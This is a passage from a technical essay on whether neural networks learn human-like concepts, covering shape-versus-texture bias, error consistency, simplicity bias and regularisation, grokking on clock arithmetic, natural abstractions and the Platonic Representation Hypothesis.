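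When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 percent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, chose the shape about 22 percent of the time, and AlexNet about 43 percent. Geirhos and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a cue. The retrained network chose the shape about 81 percent of the time. So its design allowed it to use shape, but training on ordinary photographs didn't require it to. Texture may be easier for a convolutional network to use because small filters can detect it locally, whereas a shape extends across the picture.

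Texture was a shortcut for these networks, and a year later Geirhos and other colleagues described shortcuts in general in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In their toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images of the same sort, but it called the stars moons when the shapes swapped places. Nothing in its training had distinguished shape from position, just as nothing in the stationery orders distinguished one pair of prices from another.

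Networks kept using shortcuts as they grew. Large vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and relate every patch to every other, often rely on watermarks and backgrounds, according to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025). Like the invisible features of Ilyas and colleagues, these cues do predict labels, but the two fail in different circumstances. A background misleads a network when someone photographs a cow on a beach, while an invisible feature may keep working on every normal photograph until someone deliberately tampers with the image.

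### Do networks and people make the same mistakes?

Two observers with the same accuracy can fail on entirely different images. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues proposed measuring this with *error consistency*, which uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means that both observers are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right on 80 out of 100 images. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on about 64 images (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on about 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 0.68. If they actually agree on 84 images, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. They are then both wrong on 12 images, compared with the 4 expected by chance. κ doesn't depend on which wrong answers they give, so if one observer calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a truck, they count as agreeing.

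Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks with quite different designs made very similar errors, but that the networks agreed with people little more than chance predicts. The gap has since narrowed but not closed. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unusual images for models trained on web-scale data, reports agreement scores between 0.15 and 0.45 for models compared with people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) used distorted photographs and found that people agreed with one another more than almost any model agreed with them.

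Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on black silhouettes of objects and compared their answers with those ten people gave in Geirhos's 2019 research. The people were right 72 percent of the time, and 34 of the models did better. Only four of those 34 shared people's errors as much as people share one another's (a κ of about 0.49): Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Pro.

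Newer models weren't reliably closer to people. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ, 0.59. Its successors, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, were slightly more accurate but scored only 0.33 and 0.39. The test had just 80 images, so these scores are rough. Silhouettes contain no texture, so a high score doesn't show that a model would rely more on shape than texture if both were present.

Athreya and Malladi also tested which objects models judge to be similar, by asking them to pick the odd one out of three photographed objects. The best model, GPT-5.5, made the same choice as most people 56 percent of the time. Always picking the same position would have matched 39 percent of the time. When the test is repeated with people, the majority choice stays the same about 86 percent of the time.

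Kappa (κ) has a serious weakness as a measure for systems above human level. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that κ necessarily approaches zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100 percent. Suppose a person is right on 80 of 100 images and a model on 99, and the person also makes the model's one error. They agree on 81 percent of the images, but chance agreement is 79.4 percent, so κ is only 0.08, the highest value possible at these accuracies. The limit matters much less at the accuracies in the silhouette test, where a model that is right 85 percent of the time can still reach about 0.62 against a person who is right 72 percent of the time.

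*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) mentions a proposal to remove the influence of accuracy by rescaling κ between its theoretical limits, but keeps the standard version because it is the most widely used. Even with rescaling, a superintelligence that almost never misclassified a photograph would leave almost no errors to compare, so researchers would have to find another way to learn which cues it used.

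### What scale changed

The preference for texture weakened considerably in larger models. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) that their largest model chose shape over texture 87 percent of the time on the cue-conflict images, compared with 20 to 30 percent for most earlier models. On this measure, scale had removed most of the difference between networks and people.

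In a series of studies from 2022 to 2025, Linsley, Serre and their collaborators found the opposite trend. The clearest evidence comes from the same kind of neural prediction that Yamins and colleagues had measured. Networks predicted the responses of monkey IT neurons better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70 percent, at which point they explained roughly half of the variance. Above that level, more accurate networks predicted the responses less well. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy on ImageNet, predicted them no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. The trend also reversed in a second set of recordings, which mapped how neurons responded to different parts of an image.

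A third comparison was with people, who played an online game called ClickMe in which they highlighted the parts of a picture they considered most important for recognising the object. For each network, Linsley and colleagues mapped how strongly its decision depended on each pixel, and compared the resulting map with the human maps. The best match was a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial examples, which captured about half the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched people progressively less well.

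Both trends can be real, because shape bias and these comparisons measure different things. The cue-conflict test records only whether an answer matches the shape or the texture. A network that recognised cats by the outline of the tail and a person who recognised them by the outline of the face would both score 100 percent for shape, but their importance maps would hardly overlap. A network could also classify images by shape whenever shape and texture conflict, but still use the background in ordinary photographs, where shape and texture agree.

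It also makes sense that the trend would reverse as accuracy rises. A poor network fails on many pictures that people find easy, and learning the cues people use corrects many of those failures at once. The remaining mistakes are on pictures where human cues are not enough, so further improvement has to come from something else. Linsley and colleagues suggest that networks have begun to find visual strategies that biological visual systems would struggle to use. On this account, improving accuracy moves a network towards human cues only while those cues still help it, and then begins to move it away from them.

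The choice of images may matter too. Yamins and colleagues had placed their objects on random backgrounds, so the background could not help to identify an object, as it often can in ordinary photographs. Their test therefore removed one of the main non-human cues that help networks classify ImageNet images.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did not find a reversal. In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, they compared 594 vision models with brain scans of people looking at photographs, and found that more accurate models resembled the brain more closely (r = 0.53). They write that the resemblance keeps growing even as models approach the maximum score on standard benchmarks.

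Some of the disagreement probably comes from the measurements. Shen and colleagues used functional MRI, which averages over very large numbers of neurons, whereas Linsley and colleagues used recordings from electrodes in monkeys. Shen and colleagues also measured the overall similarity of two sets of activity, without fitting a weighted sum to each neuron. Their statistics would not easily reveal a reversal either, because a correlation across all 594 models can be positive even if the trend turns down among the most accurate ones, and the logarithmic curve they use to describe the relationship cannot change direction.

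Linsley and colleagues also looked for what made some highly accurate networks better than others at predicting the activity of neurons. Among less accurate networks, ImageNet accuracy and the amount of training data both mattered. Among the most accurate ones, neither helped to explain the differences, nor did the number of parameters, the number of layers or the type of architecture. Training a network to match the human importance maps improved its predictions for IT neurons, so the networks could use more human-like cues, but ordinary training on images and labels no longer led them to do so.

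## What regularisation selects for in trained networks, since 2018

Photographs contain too many cues for anyone to work out exactly why a network relies on one rather than another. An invented task with two cues is easier to check. Suppose every object has a label s, which is either +1 or −1. Cue A always equals s, and cue B always equals 10s. A might be the object's outline, which people would use, and B its texture. The network computes

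output = wA × A + wB × B

and gets every label exactly right if wA + 10wB = 1. It could use the outline alone (wA = 1, wB = 0), which costs 1 in squared weights, or the texture alone (wA = 0, wB = 0.1), which costs 0.01. The cheapest solution is wA = 1/101 and wB = 10/101, and there the texture supplies 100/101 of the output, or 99 percent. If the network later meets an object with the outline of one category and the texture of the other, so that A is 1 and B is −10, the output is about −0.98. The network goes with the texture.

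Weight decay, which makes no reference to people, favours B here because a strong signal needs only a small weight. As with the pencils counted in pairs, changing the units changes the solution. If B were recorded as 0.1 instead of 10, the outline would supply 99 percent.

A signal can also be strong because it is repeated. If the texture reaches the network as 100 separate units and the outline as one, all equal to s, the solution with the lowest penalty gives all 101 units the same weight, and the texture again supplies 99 percent of the output. Texture tends to fill many patches of a photograph, while an outline occurs once, so repetition may partly explain why image networks found texture so easy to use.

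The training data can outweigh the penalty if the penalty is weak enough. Suppose the texture (B) points the wrong way in 1 percent of the training examples, so only the outline fits them all. With average squared error as the loss and a penalty strength λ of 0.1, the best compromise has the texture contributing 0.70 to the output on an ordinary example and the outline 0.29. With λ = 0.001, the texture contributes 0.02 and the outline 0.98. In this example, stronger regularisation makes the network less human-like.

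### Simple in which language?

The size of the weights is a parochial way to measure simplicity, and one might hope for a neutral one. The usual candidate is Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. The program has to be in some language, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much the language matters. For any two general-purpose programming languages L and M, there is a constant c such that

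|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c for every x

The proof is that any M program can run in L with an interpreter for M in front of it, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on x. The same holds in the other direction, so the constant is at most the length of the longer interpreter.

Simplicity is nearly objective for an object of a billion bits, because the constant is negligible by comparison. But a learner has to choose between solutions, and the difference in length between two solutions can easily be smaller than the constant. If one solution takes 1,000 bits in L and the other takes 1,200, and c is 5,000, the theorem allows the opposite order in M.

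More data solves only part of this problem. If two solutions predict different labels for the training examples, enough examples will outweigh any constant. If they agree on every example, as the outline and the texture did before the exceptions were added, the choice of language can determine which has the shorter description. Brains and networks are not programming languages, but they differ in a similar way. People are born with some machinery for handling objects, faces and other people, so a description in those terms is short for them, whereas a network has to learn the terms first.

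A short program may also be slow. Perfect chess has a very short program, which tries every continuation to the end of the game and picks the best, but nobody could wait for its first move. A grandmaster's knowledge of positions would take far longer to write down and yields a good move in seconds. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that counts both:

cost = length of program + log₂(running time)

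Each doubling of a program's running time counts as much as one extra bit of length. A neural network limits time more strictly, since an input passes through a fixed number of layers. Language models can compute for longer by writing out intermediate steps. The network limits length less, because it has billions of weights in which to store things. It would probably favour solutions that apply many rules at once over solutions that apply a few rules many times in a row. People also have to act quickly, but they can stop and work through a problem on paper.

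### Simplicity without a penalty

Explicit penalties are not the main reason why networks do well on new data. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) cites experiments from 2017 in which networks generalised well without weight decay, dropout or early stopping. The experiments also showed that networks can memorise photographs with random labels almost as quickly as they learn the true ones. So these networks could have memorised the true labels too, and something other than an explicit penalty led them to a solution that generalises.

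Valle Pérez and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that many settings of the weights produce the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. A network can answer "yes" to every input with little more than a large constant in its last unit, so the other weights can take almost any values. To answer "yes" to an arbitrary list of inputs and "no" to the rest, it needs many weights to be just right. Weights picked at random would therefore produce the first function often and the second almost never.

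They borrow a bound from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with description length:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and K(f) is an estimate of f's Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute exactly. The constants a and b depend on the network's design but not on f. If a is 1, adding ten bits to K(f) lowers the upper bound on P(f) about a thousandfold.

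They tried this on a network with seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one yes/no output. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies followed a formula that gives the most common function a probability of about 1 percent. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. Every common function had a highly compressible list of outputs. A convolutional network applied to 1,000 photographs showed a similar pattern.

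The evidence that networks favour simple functions comes from the experiments, because the bound is only an upper limit. Valle Pérez and colleagues are clear that it describes what a bias must look like if there is one. The experiments also show a drawback of the bias, since the small network generalised badly when the function it had to learn was complex. Several measures of complexity gave roughly the same results but differed in which regularities they could detect. The researchers left open which measure best captures real-world regularities, and the question of convergence depends heavily on the answer.

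Chris Mingard and colleagues compared trained networks with randomly weighted ones in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a few examples at a time. For a given training set, they estimated how often SGD arrives at each function. They also estimated how often the same function would appear if they drew weights at random and kept only those that fit the training set, which is a form of Bayesian inference. The two probabilities matched closely across several standard networks and datasets, and a tiny fraction of the possible functions accounted for most of the probability in both. The paper concludes that SGD is not the primary source of inductive bias, although the choice of optimiser has smaller effects.

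Networks of the same design should converge on similar behaviour, since they all draw from the same small set of likely functions, but this isn't evidence that the set includes the function humans compute.

The list also changes with the network's design. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Damien Teney and colleagues varied the components of untrained networks with random weights. Networks made of ReLUs, the standard units that output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged, mostly produce simple functions. With other kinds of unit, this preference can weaken or turn into a preference for complex functions, and they report that one can build a network that favours any chosen level of complexity. Transformers inherit the biases of their components.

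Not all neural networks are biased towards simple functions. Engineers settled on the components of current networks because they worked on the tasks engineers tried, which were mostly tasks that people care about and can do. This loosely links the bias of current networks to human interests, but the link could weaken if AI systems are designed for problems that no person can solve.

### When the simpler solution is less accurate

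Valle Pérez and Mingard were concerned with solutions that fit the training data perfectly. A simple solution can also win while fitting worse, as the texture did when 1 percent of the examples contradicted it. *Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over more than two decades, gives a formula for this. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain it with two competing solutions. With n training examples, each solution has a cost of approximately

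n × loss + c × log n

The *local learning coefficient*, c, measures how precisely the weights have to be set. It is low when many nearby settings do equally well. A Bayesian learner puts most of its probability on the solution with the lower free energy, which increases with both training loss and c.

The loss is multiplied by n, the number of training examples, but the complexity coefficient only by log n, so with enough data the more accurate solution is favoured. Suppose the simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher and a coefficient 100 lower. It is still favoured while n / log n is below 100 / 0.01 = 10,000, which (with natural logarithms) means up to about 117,000 examples. Human categories have many exceptions that rarely come up, such as whales not being fish, and a learner that favours simplicity in this way would drop them first. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about this happening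 to exceptions in human values, though alignment researchers disagree about what simplicity bias implies for AI risk.

The formula is a theorem about Bayesian learners with many examples, and its extension to gradient descent is a hypothesis. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues support the hypothesis with one experiment by Carroll and colleagues, who trained transformers to infer a linear relationship from the examples in their input. The transformers first approached a solution that works for any such relationship, then moved to one based on memorised relationships from training. The general solution had the lower estimated coefficient, so training went from simple to complex, as the formula predicts if later training resembles having more data.

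The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* disputes how much the theory explains. It describes a rival calculation, confirmed by experiment, in which the total volume of good weight settings depends, to a first approximation, on a fixed number of degrees of freedom per unit. On that account, the flat region around any particular solution, which c describes, does not determine the outcome in the relevant conditions. This would change the measure of simplicity and therefore the prediction of which solution is favoured.

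### Addition on a clock

The best-understood case of regularisation at work is clock arithmetic, which Minsky had dismissed as useless for keeping track of things. In *Grokking* (2022), Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on part of each table of such sums and tested them on the rest. The networks soon memorised the sums they had seen but failed on the others. Much later, with more training on the same data, they began to get those right too. Power and colleagues called this delayed success *grokking*.

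*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) shows a typical run, in which a transformer learned division with a 97-hour clock. The transformer got 99 percent of its training problems right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the withheld problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99 percent after about 79,000.

Weight decay may explain the delay. Once the network has memorised its examples, the loss is almost zero and barely changes the weights, but the weight-decay penalty keeps shrinking them. A general method reuses the same weights for every example, so it incurs a smaller penalty than a memorised table, which needs some weight for each entry. The penalty therefore slowly pushes the network towards the general method.

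Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered one of these networks in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) to find its general method. Their transformer added numbers on a 113-hour clock. To add 9 and 7 on a 12-hour clock, a person would probably say 16, subtract 12 and get 4. The transformer had learned to treat the numbers as rotations and combine them. In 12-hour terms, 9 is a rotation of 270 degrees and 7 is a rotation of 210 degrees. Together they make 480 degrees, which is one full turn plus 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock.

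The network has no protractor, so it represents each number a by the cosine and sine of its angle wa, where w is the angle for one hour. It then combines two numbers with the identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally it gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

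On a single clock face, neighbouring answers get nearly the same score. For 9 + 7, the correct answer 4 scores 1, and its neighbours 3 and 5 each score 0.87. The network therefore uses several faces that turn at different speeds and adds up the scores. On a second face, where each hour is 150 degrees instead of 30, the answer 4 again scores 1, but 3 and 5 each score −0.87. Over both faces, 4 scores 2, its neighbours score 0, and no wrong answer scores more than 1. Nanda's network relied on five such speeds. When the researchers removed the activity at those speeds, the network could no longer add, but removing the other activity instead did no harm.

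The rotation method developed gradually while the network was still relying on its memorised answers. The jump in accuracy came in a late phase that Nanda and colleagues call cleanup, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised table.

Regularisation selected the solution that generalises, and the network reached the same answers as a person but with a different algorithm. People can understand that algorithm, which works like turning the hand of a clock and uses trigonometry that is centuries old. The comparison with people was also not quite fair, because the network received each number as a separate symbol, with no digits and no indication that 8 comes after 7. A person given 113 unfamiliar symbols and a partial table of sums would have no use for carrying either. The experiment shows that weight decay can favour a general method over a memorised one, but it is weaker evidence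 about which general method weight decay would favour for a learner who sees numbers as people do.

Weight decay isn't indispensable, either. Sheppard and colleagues cite studies in which networks grokked without it, in one case while their weights were growing.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that two networks can even learn different methods for the same sums. Some networks use the rotation method, which the researchers called the Clock and which adds two angles. Others use the Pizza, which takes the average of two points on the clock face. For example, 9 + 7 and 1 + 3 both equal 4 on a clock. The midpoint of 9 and 7 lies towards 8 o'clock and the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, so both are on the same line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, and the lines cut the face into pizza slices.

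Averaging is easy for a network, but it fails when two numbers are opposite each other on a face. The point halfway between 5 and 11 is the centre, which lies on every line and so does not identify an answer. When two numbers are nearly opposite on one face, a Pizza network has to rely on other faces where they are not.

Zhong and colleagues could switch networks between two methods, the Clock and the Pizza, by changing the networks' width and the strength of their attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of a transformer's input influences the others. Networks tended to use the Pizza when attention was fixed so that both numbers always counted equally, and the Clock when they had full attention. Both methods place the numbers on circles, so the networks' representations converged more than their algorithms did. But if a change in attention is enough to switch a network's algorithm,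 there is little reason to expect a network to use the same algorithm as a brain.

### Tangled networks behind correct pictures

A rotation on a circle is a tidy solution, but networks can also give correct answers with disorganised internals. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a picture of a skull. The skull comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing, from 15 at a time, the parents of the next generation. A small neural network generated each picture by taking each pixel's position and outputting its colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, and researchers can also display the activity of each internal unit as a picture.

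Kumar and colleagues took the skull network's design, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two images look identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and lasts, and different units correspond to the shape of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained copy, the units show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the final output. When the researchers changed single weights in the bred network, the mouth opened wider or one eye winked, whereas the same kind of change in the copy produced meaningless distortions.

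They call the copy's representation *fractured*, because it handles the two sides of the face separately, and *entangled*, because things that should vary independently affect one another. They call the bred network's representation *unified* and *factored*.

The bred network's representations are clearly the more human-like of the two, since people also see a face as a symmetrical thing with a mouth that opens. But human choices helped produce this likeness. Users had settled on symmetrical pictures long before anything looked like a skull, and the later pictures inherited the symmetry. The breeding algorithm also began with tiny networks and enlarged them gradually. That alone does not seem to be enough, because when the same algorithm had to reproduce finished Picbreeder pictures in an earlier experiment, with no people choosing along the way, the networks came out considerably more bloated.

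Kumar and colleagues also deny that compression would solve the problem. The shortest description of one motionless skull does not require a separate control for the jaw. A penalty on description length might therefore produce a network that stores the symmetry once but has no distinct representation of the mouth.

It is uncertain whether any of this applies to large models. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 three times to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 each time. When they asked it three times to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it incorrectly answered 10 each time. They infer that GPT-3 had separate procedures for adding different things, but six answers are weak evidence about its mechanisms. GPT-4 got both sums right, which could mean either that it had unified its arithmetic or that it had seen more examples of adding birds. Better evidence comes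 from inspecting a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, which kept track of the board with a large collection of narrow rules. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to square A4 while squares B4 and C4 were occupied.

Kumar and colleagues tested the objection that the patches might look orderly in combinations of units rather than single units. They recombined the units and changed many weights at once in random directions, and the copy still looked disorganised. A stronger objection is that the skull is an unfair test. The training data included every pixel, so there was nothing left to generalise to, and a network that drew each side separately did no worse for it. In modular addition, by contrast, a network that only memorised failed on the withheld sums. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many different skulls might lead a network to discover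 symmetry, but they had not tried it. They also point out that examples will always be few at the frontiers of knowledge.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient descent does better with the right architecture. The researchers trained a network to draw the skull, then repeatedly removed units that duplicated others in the same layer and retrained the rest. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its units became noticeably more symmetrical. Each picture also had a best number of layers, and networks with fewer or more layers did worse.

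To score a network, Do and colleagues disturbed each weight in turn and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed a skull. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored zero with the same number of weights, so it matters which connections remain as well as how many. The test is lenient, because a weight that hardly affects the picture also passes. Even with the original connections in place, training never recovered the original solution.

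A new kind of regularisation may help more. The "UFO" of Sheppard and colleagues, whose co-authors include two of Kumar's, is a second network that tries to compress the activity of the first. Training then minimises

total = task loss + λ × compression error

which has the familiar form, except that the penalty now falls on activity that the second network cannot reconstruct from a much shorter code. Because the second network has little capacity, it can only reconstruct regular patterns. Networks trained in this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly developed visibly more regular units. On the 97-hour clock, adding the new penalty to weight decay made a typical network grok in about a twelfth of the steps.

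Unlike regularisers designed to favour human-like solutions, this one uses no information about people and rewards regularity of any kind. Whether that is enough to produce human concepts depends on whether there is only one regular way to represent something. Lehman and Stanley (2026) argue in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* that there are nearly always several.

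Their example is the V-shaped function y = |x|, which a network can represent with two ReLUs and a single slope k:

y = k × (relu(x) + relu(−x))

When a network built by hand in this way learns a slightly steeper slope from positive values of x alone, k changes, and the left side of the V changes with it. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained such networks towards a new slope and back again, using only the right half. The hand-built networks kept the left half largely intact, while networks that had learned the V from scratch lost much more of it. This advantage disappeared when the new slope was too far from the old one.

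But anyone who has seen the V only between −1 and 1 could just as well take it for part of a zigzag that repeats forever. The zigzag is also unified and has its own natural controls, such as how often it repeats. Both fit every observation equally well, but at x = 2 the V gives 2 and the zigzag gives 0.

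## Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts, since 2019

If the same data often have several regular descriptions, like the V and the zigzag, two capable learners might end up with different concepts. In November 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reported a conjecture by Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Olah expected networks to approach human concepts first and move away from them later. Hubinger wrote the post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, after long exchanges with Olah, but warned that it was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

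Olah conjectured that how easily people can understand a network changes as it gets stronger. Very simple models are easy to understand, because a person can see what each number does. Somewhat stronger models are confusing. Olah thought this was because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need, so they use muddled versions instead. Still stronger models become clearer again, and his example was that the image network InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected this to continue until about human level, after which he thought networks would move on to concepts that are just as crisp but alien to people.

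In 2019 the evidence for this pattern was mostly the impressions of people who had looked inside image networks, and no one had tested the predicted fall at the end. Linsley and colleagues later found a similar rise and fall when they compared image networks with monkey neurons and human importance maps. Hubinger suspected that the predicted fall depends on who is looking, since an overseer with AI assistance might still understand the concepts after an unaided person no longer could.

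A concept that people can understand is also not necessarily one they use, as the rotation method for clock arithmetic showed.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, proposed a reason why learners should share concepts. His *natural abstraction hypothesis*, set out in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), combines three claims. The first is that most details of a physical system make no difference far away from it, so a short summary contains nearly everything that matters elsewhere. The second is that the concepts people use every day are summaries of this kind, and the third is that a wide variety of learners will find roughly the same summaries. For example, a person or robot dodging a stone needs to know its size, position and speed, but not the position of every atom.

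Wentworth and David Lorell later turned part of this into mathematics, in posts from 2023 onwards and in the paper *Natural Latents* (2025). A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Suppose the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) ≈ P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0

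The condition on the first line, *mediation*, means that the two parts are nearly independent once Λ is known, so learning X₁ tells you almost nothing more about X₂. The condition on the second line is called *redundancy* because each part alone nearly determines Λ. Here H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁.

The temperature of a gas in a closed box meets both conditions. Let X₁ be the positions and speeds of all molecules in a region on the left, and X₂ the same for a region far away on the right. If you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing else about the molecules on the right from those on the left. You can also work out the temperature from either region alone, because even a cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, enough for their average energy to give the temperature to within a few millionths of a degree.

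Most other variables fail one condition. The position of one molecule on the left is not redundant, because it cannot be learned from the right side. Whether the gas is above or below freezing is redundant but does not mediate, because someone who knows only that it is above freezing can still learn from the left side whether the right side is at 20 degrees or 25.

### What the theorem guarantees

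Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. Alice's model contains the temperature, Λ. All we know about Bob's latent, B, is that it mediates between the two regions. The theorem implies that B must determine the temperature.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Once we fix the value of B, the two regions are independent, so a temperature reading from the left is independent of one from the right. But the two readings always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. So each value of B goes with exactly one temperature.

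When the conditions hold only approximately, Bob's remaining uncertainty about the temperature is at most the sum of three errors:

H(Λ | B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | B) + H(Λ | X₁) + H(Λ | X₂)

The term I(X₁; X₂ | B) is the information, in bits, that the two regions still share once B is known. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept under different labels, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that weaker conditions cannot guarantee such a translation without further assumptions about the agents.

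The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions, but learners with different inductive biases often don't. The shopper and the machine in the stationery example agree about every order they have seen, but not about the price of a notebook alone, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It also assumes that the agents divide their observations into the same parts, and that the world contains a natural latent for those parts. Species is a good candidate, because every cell of a cat contains cat DNA. But no cell reveals whether the cat is a pet, and many human concepts are more like "pet" in this respect. The theorem also concerns only the information a latent contains. Bob's latent might encode the temperature in a form that Alice would find hard to read, and he might never use it in his reasoning.

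The two conditions also suggest what could happen above human level. Suppose Bob is a superintelligence that can predict fine correlations between the two regions, which Alice treats as noise. For Bob, the temperature no longer mediates between the regions, so he needs a richer latent. But the temperature can still be worked out from either region, so Bob's latent determines it, whereas Alice can't work out his latent from hers. A superintelligence would then retain the information in those human concepts that are redundant, and add concepts that people lack. By contrast, Olah's conjecture, as Hubinger describes it, is that models move away from human concepts.

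### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies if two learners agree in their predictions. By 2024 there were enough large networks to check directly whether different learners represent things alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that networks with different designs, objectives and kinds of data are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real objects. In their analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks infer the world that produced them.

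A vision model and a language model take different inputs, so Huh and colleagues compared them using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision model received only the pictures and the language model only the captions. For each picture, the researchers listed the ten other pictures that produced the most similar activity in the vision model. They did the same for each caption in the language model, and counted how many items were on both lists:

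score = average of (number of shared neighbours ÷ 10)

If the vision model places a photograph of a lighthouse near ten others, and the language model places the captions of three of those ten near the lighthouse's caption, the photograph scores 0.3. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model predicted text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models, in a roughly linear relationship. Language models that agreed more with a vision model also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones differed from one another. But the highest score between vision and language was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether that is strong agreement with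 some noise or weak agreement with a lot still to explain.

One of their tests did involve human perception. They arranged colours by how often those colours occur close together in photographs, and then by how language models represent them. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard map of how similar colours look to people.

### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures towards convergence. The first is the number of tasks, since fewer representations are good enough for a hundred tasks than for one. The second is capacity. If there is a single best representation, large networks are more likely to be able to express it, while small ones reach different approximations. The third is simplicity bias. A large network could fit the same data in far more ways than a small one, but it tends towards the simplest, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with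 size.

The pressure to perform many tasks is the one most likely to apply to people too, since they also use one brain for thousands of purposes. The capacity argument assumes that a single best representation exists. The simplicity argument holds only if the same things are simple for both learners, which may well be true of two transformers but might not be true of a transformer and a brain.

They also give a mathematical argument for one family of learners. These learners see pairs of observations and learn to tell whether the two occurred close together. With enough data, the similarity that such a learner assigns to a and b approaches, up to a constant,

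log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose the sea appears in 10 percent of scenes, sand in 10 percent, and both in 5 percent. The ratio is 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 5, so they occur together five times as often as they would by chance. If every event in the world has exactly one picture and one sentence, the ratio is 5 in both photographs and text, and a learner trained on photographs arrives at the same similarities as one trained on text.

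Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues mention the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, which words may not capture, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to photograph. They suggest that two models can agree only as far as their inputs contain the same information. In line with this, agreement rose when the captions were longer and more detailed.

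They raise two other limits to the argument that matter for superintelligence. AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make systems more human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. A system built for one purpose may also do better with shortcuts or with representations detached from reality, so the argument applies only to systems that must do many things well.

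### Correcting for chance

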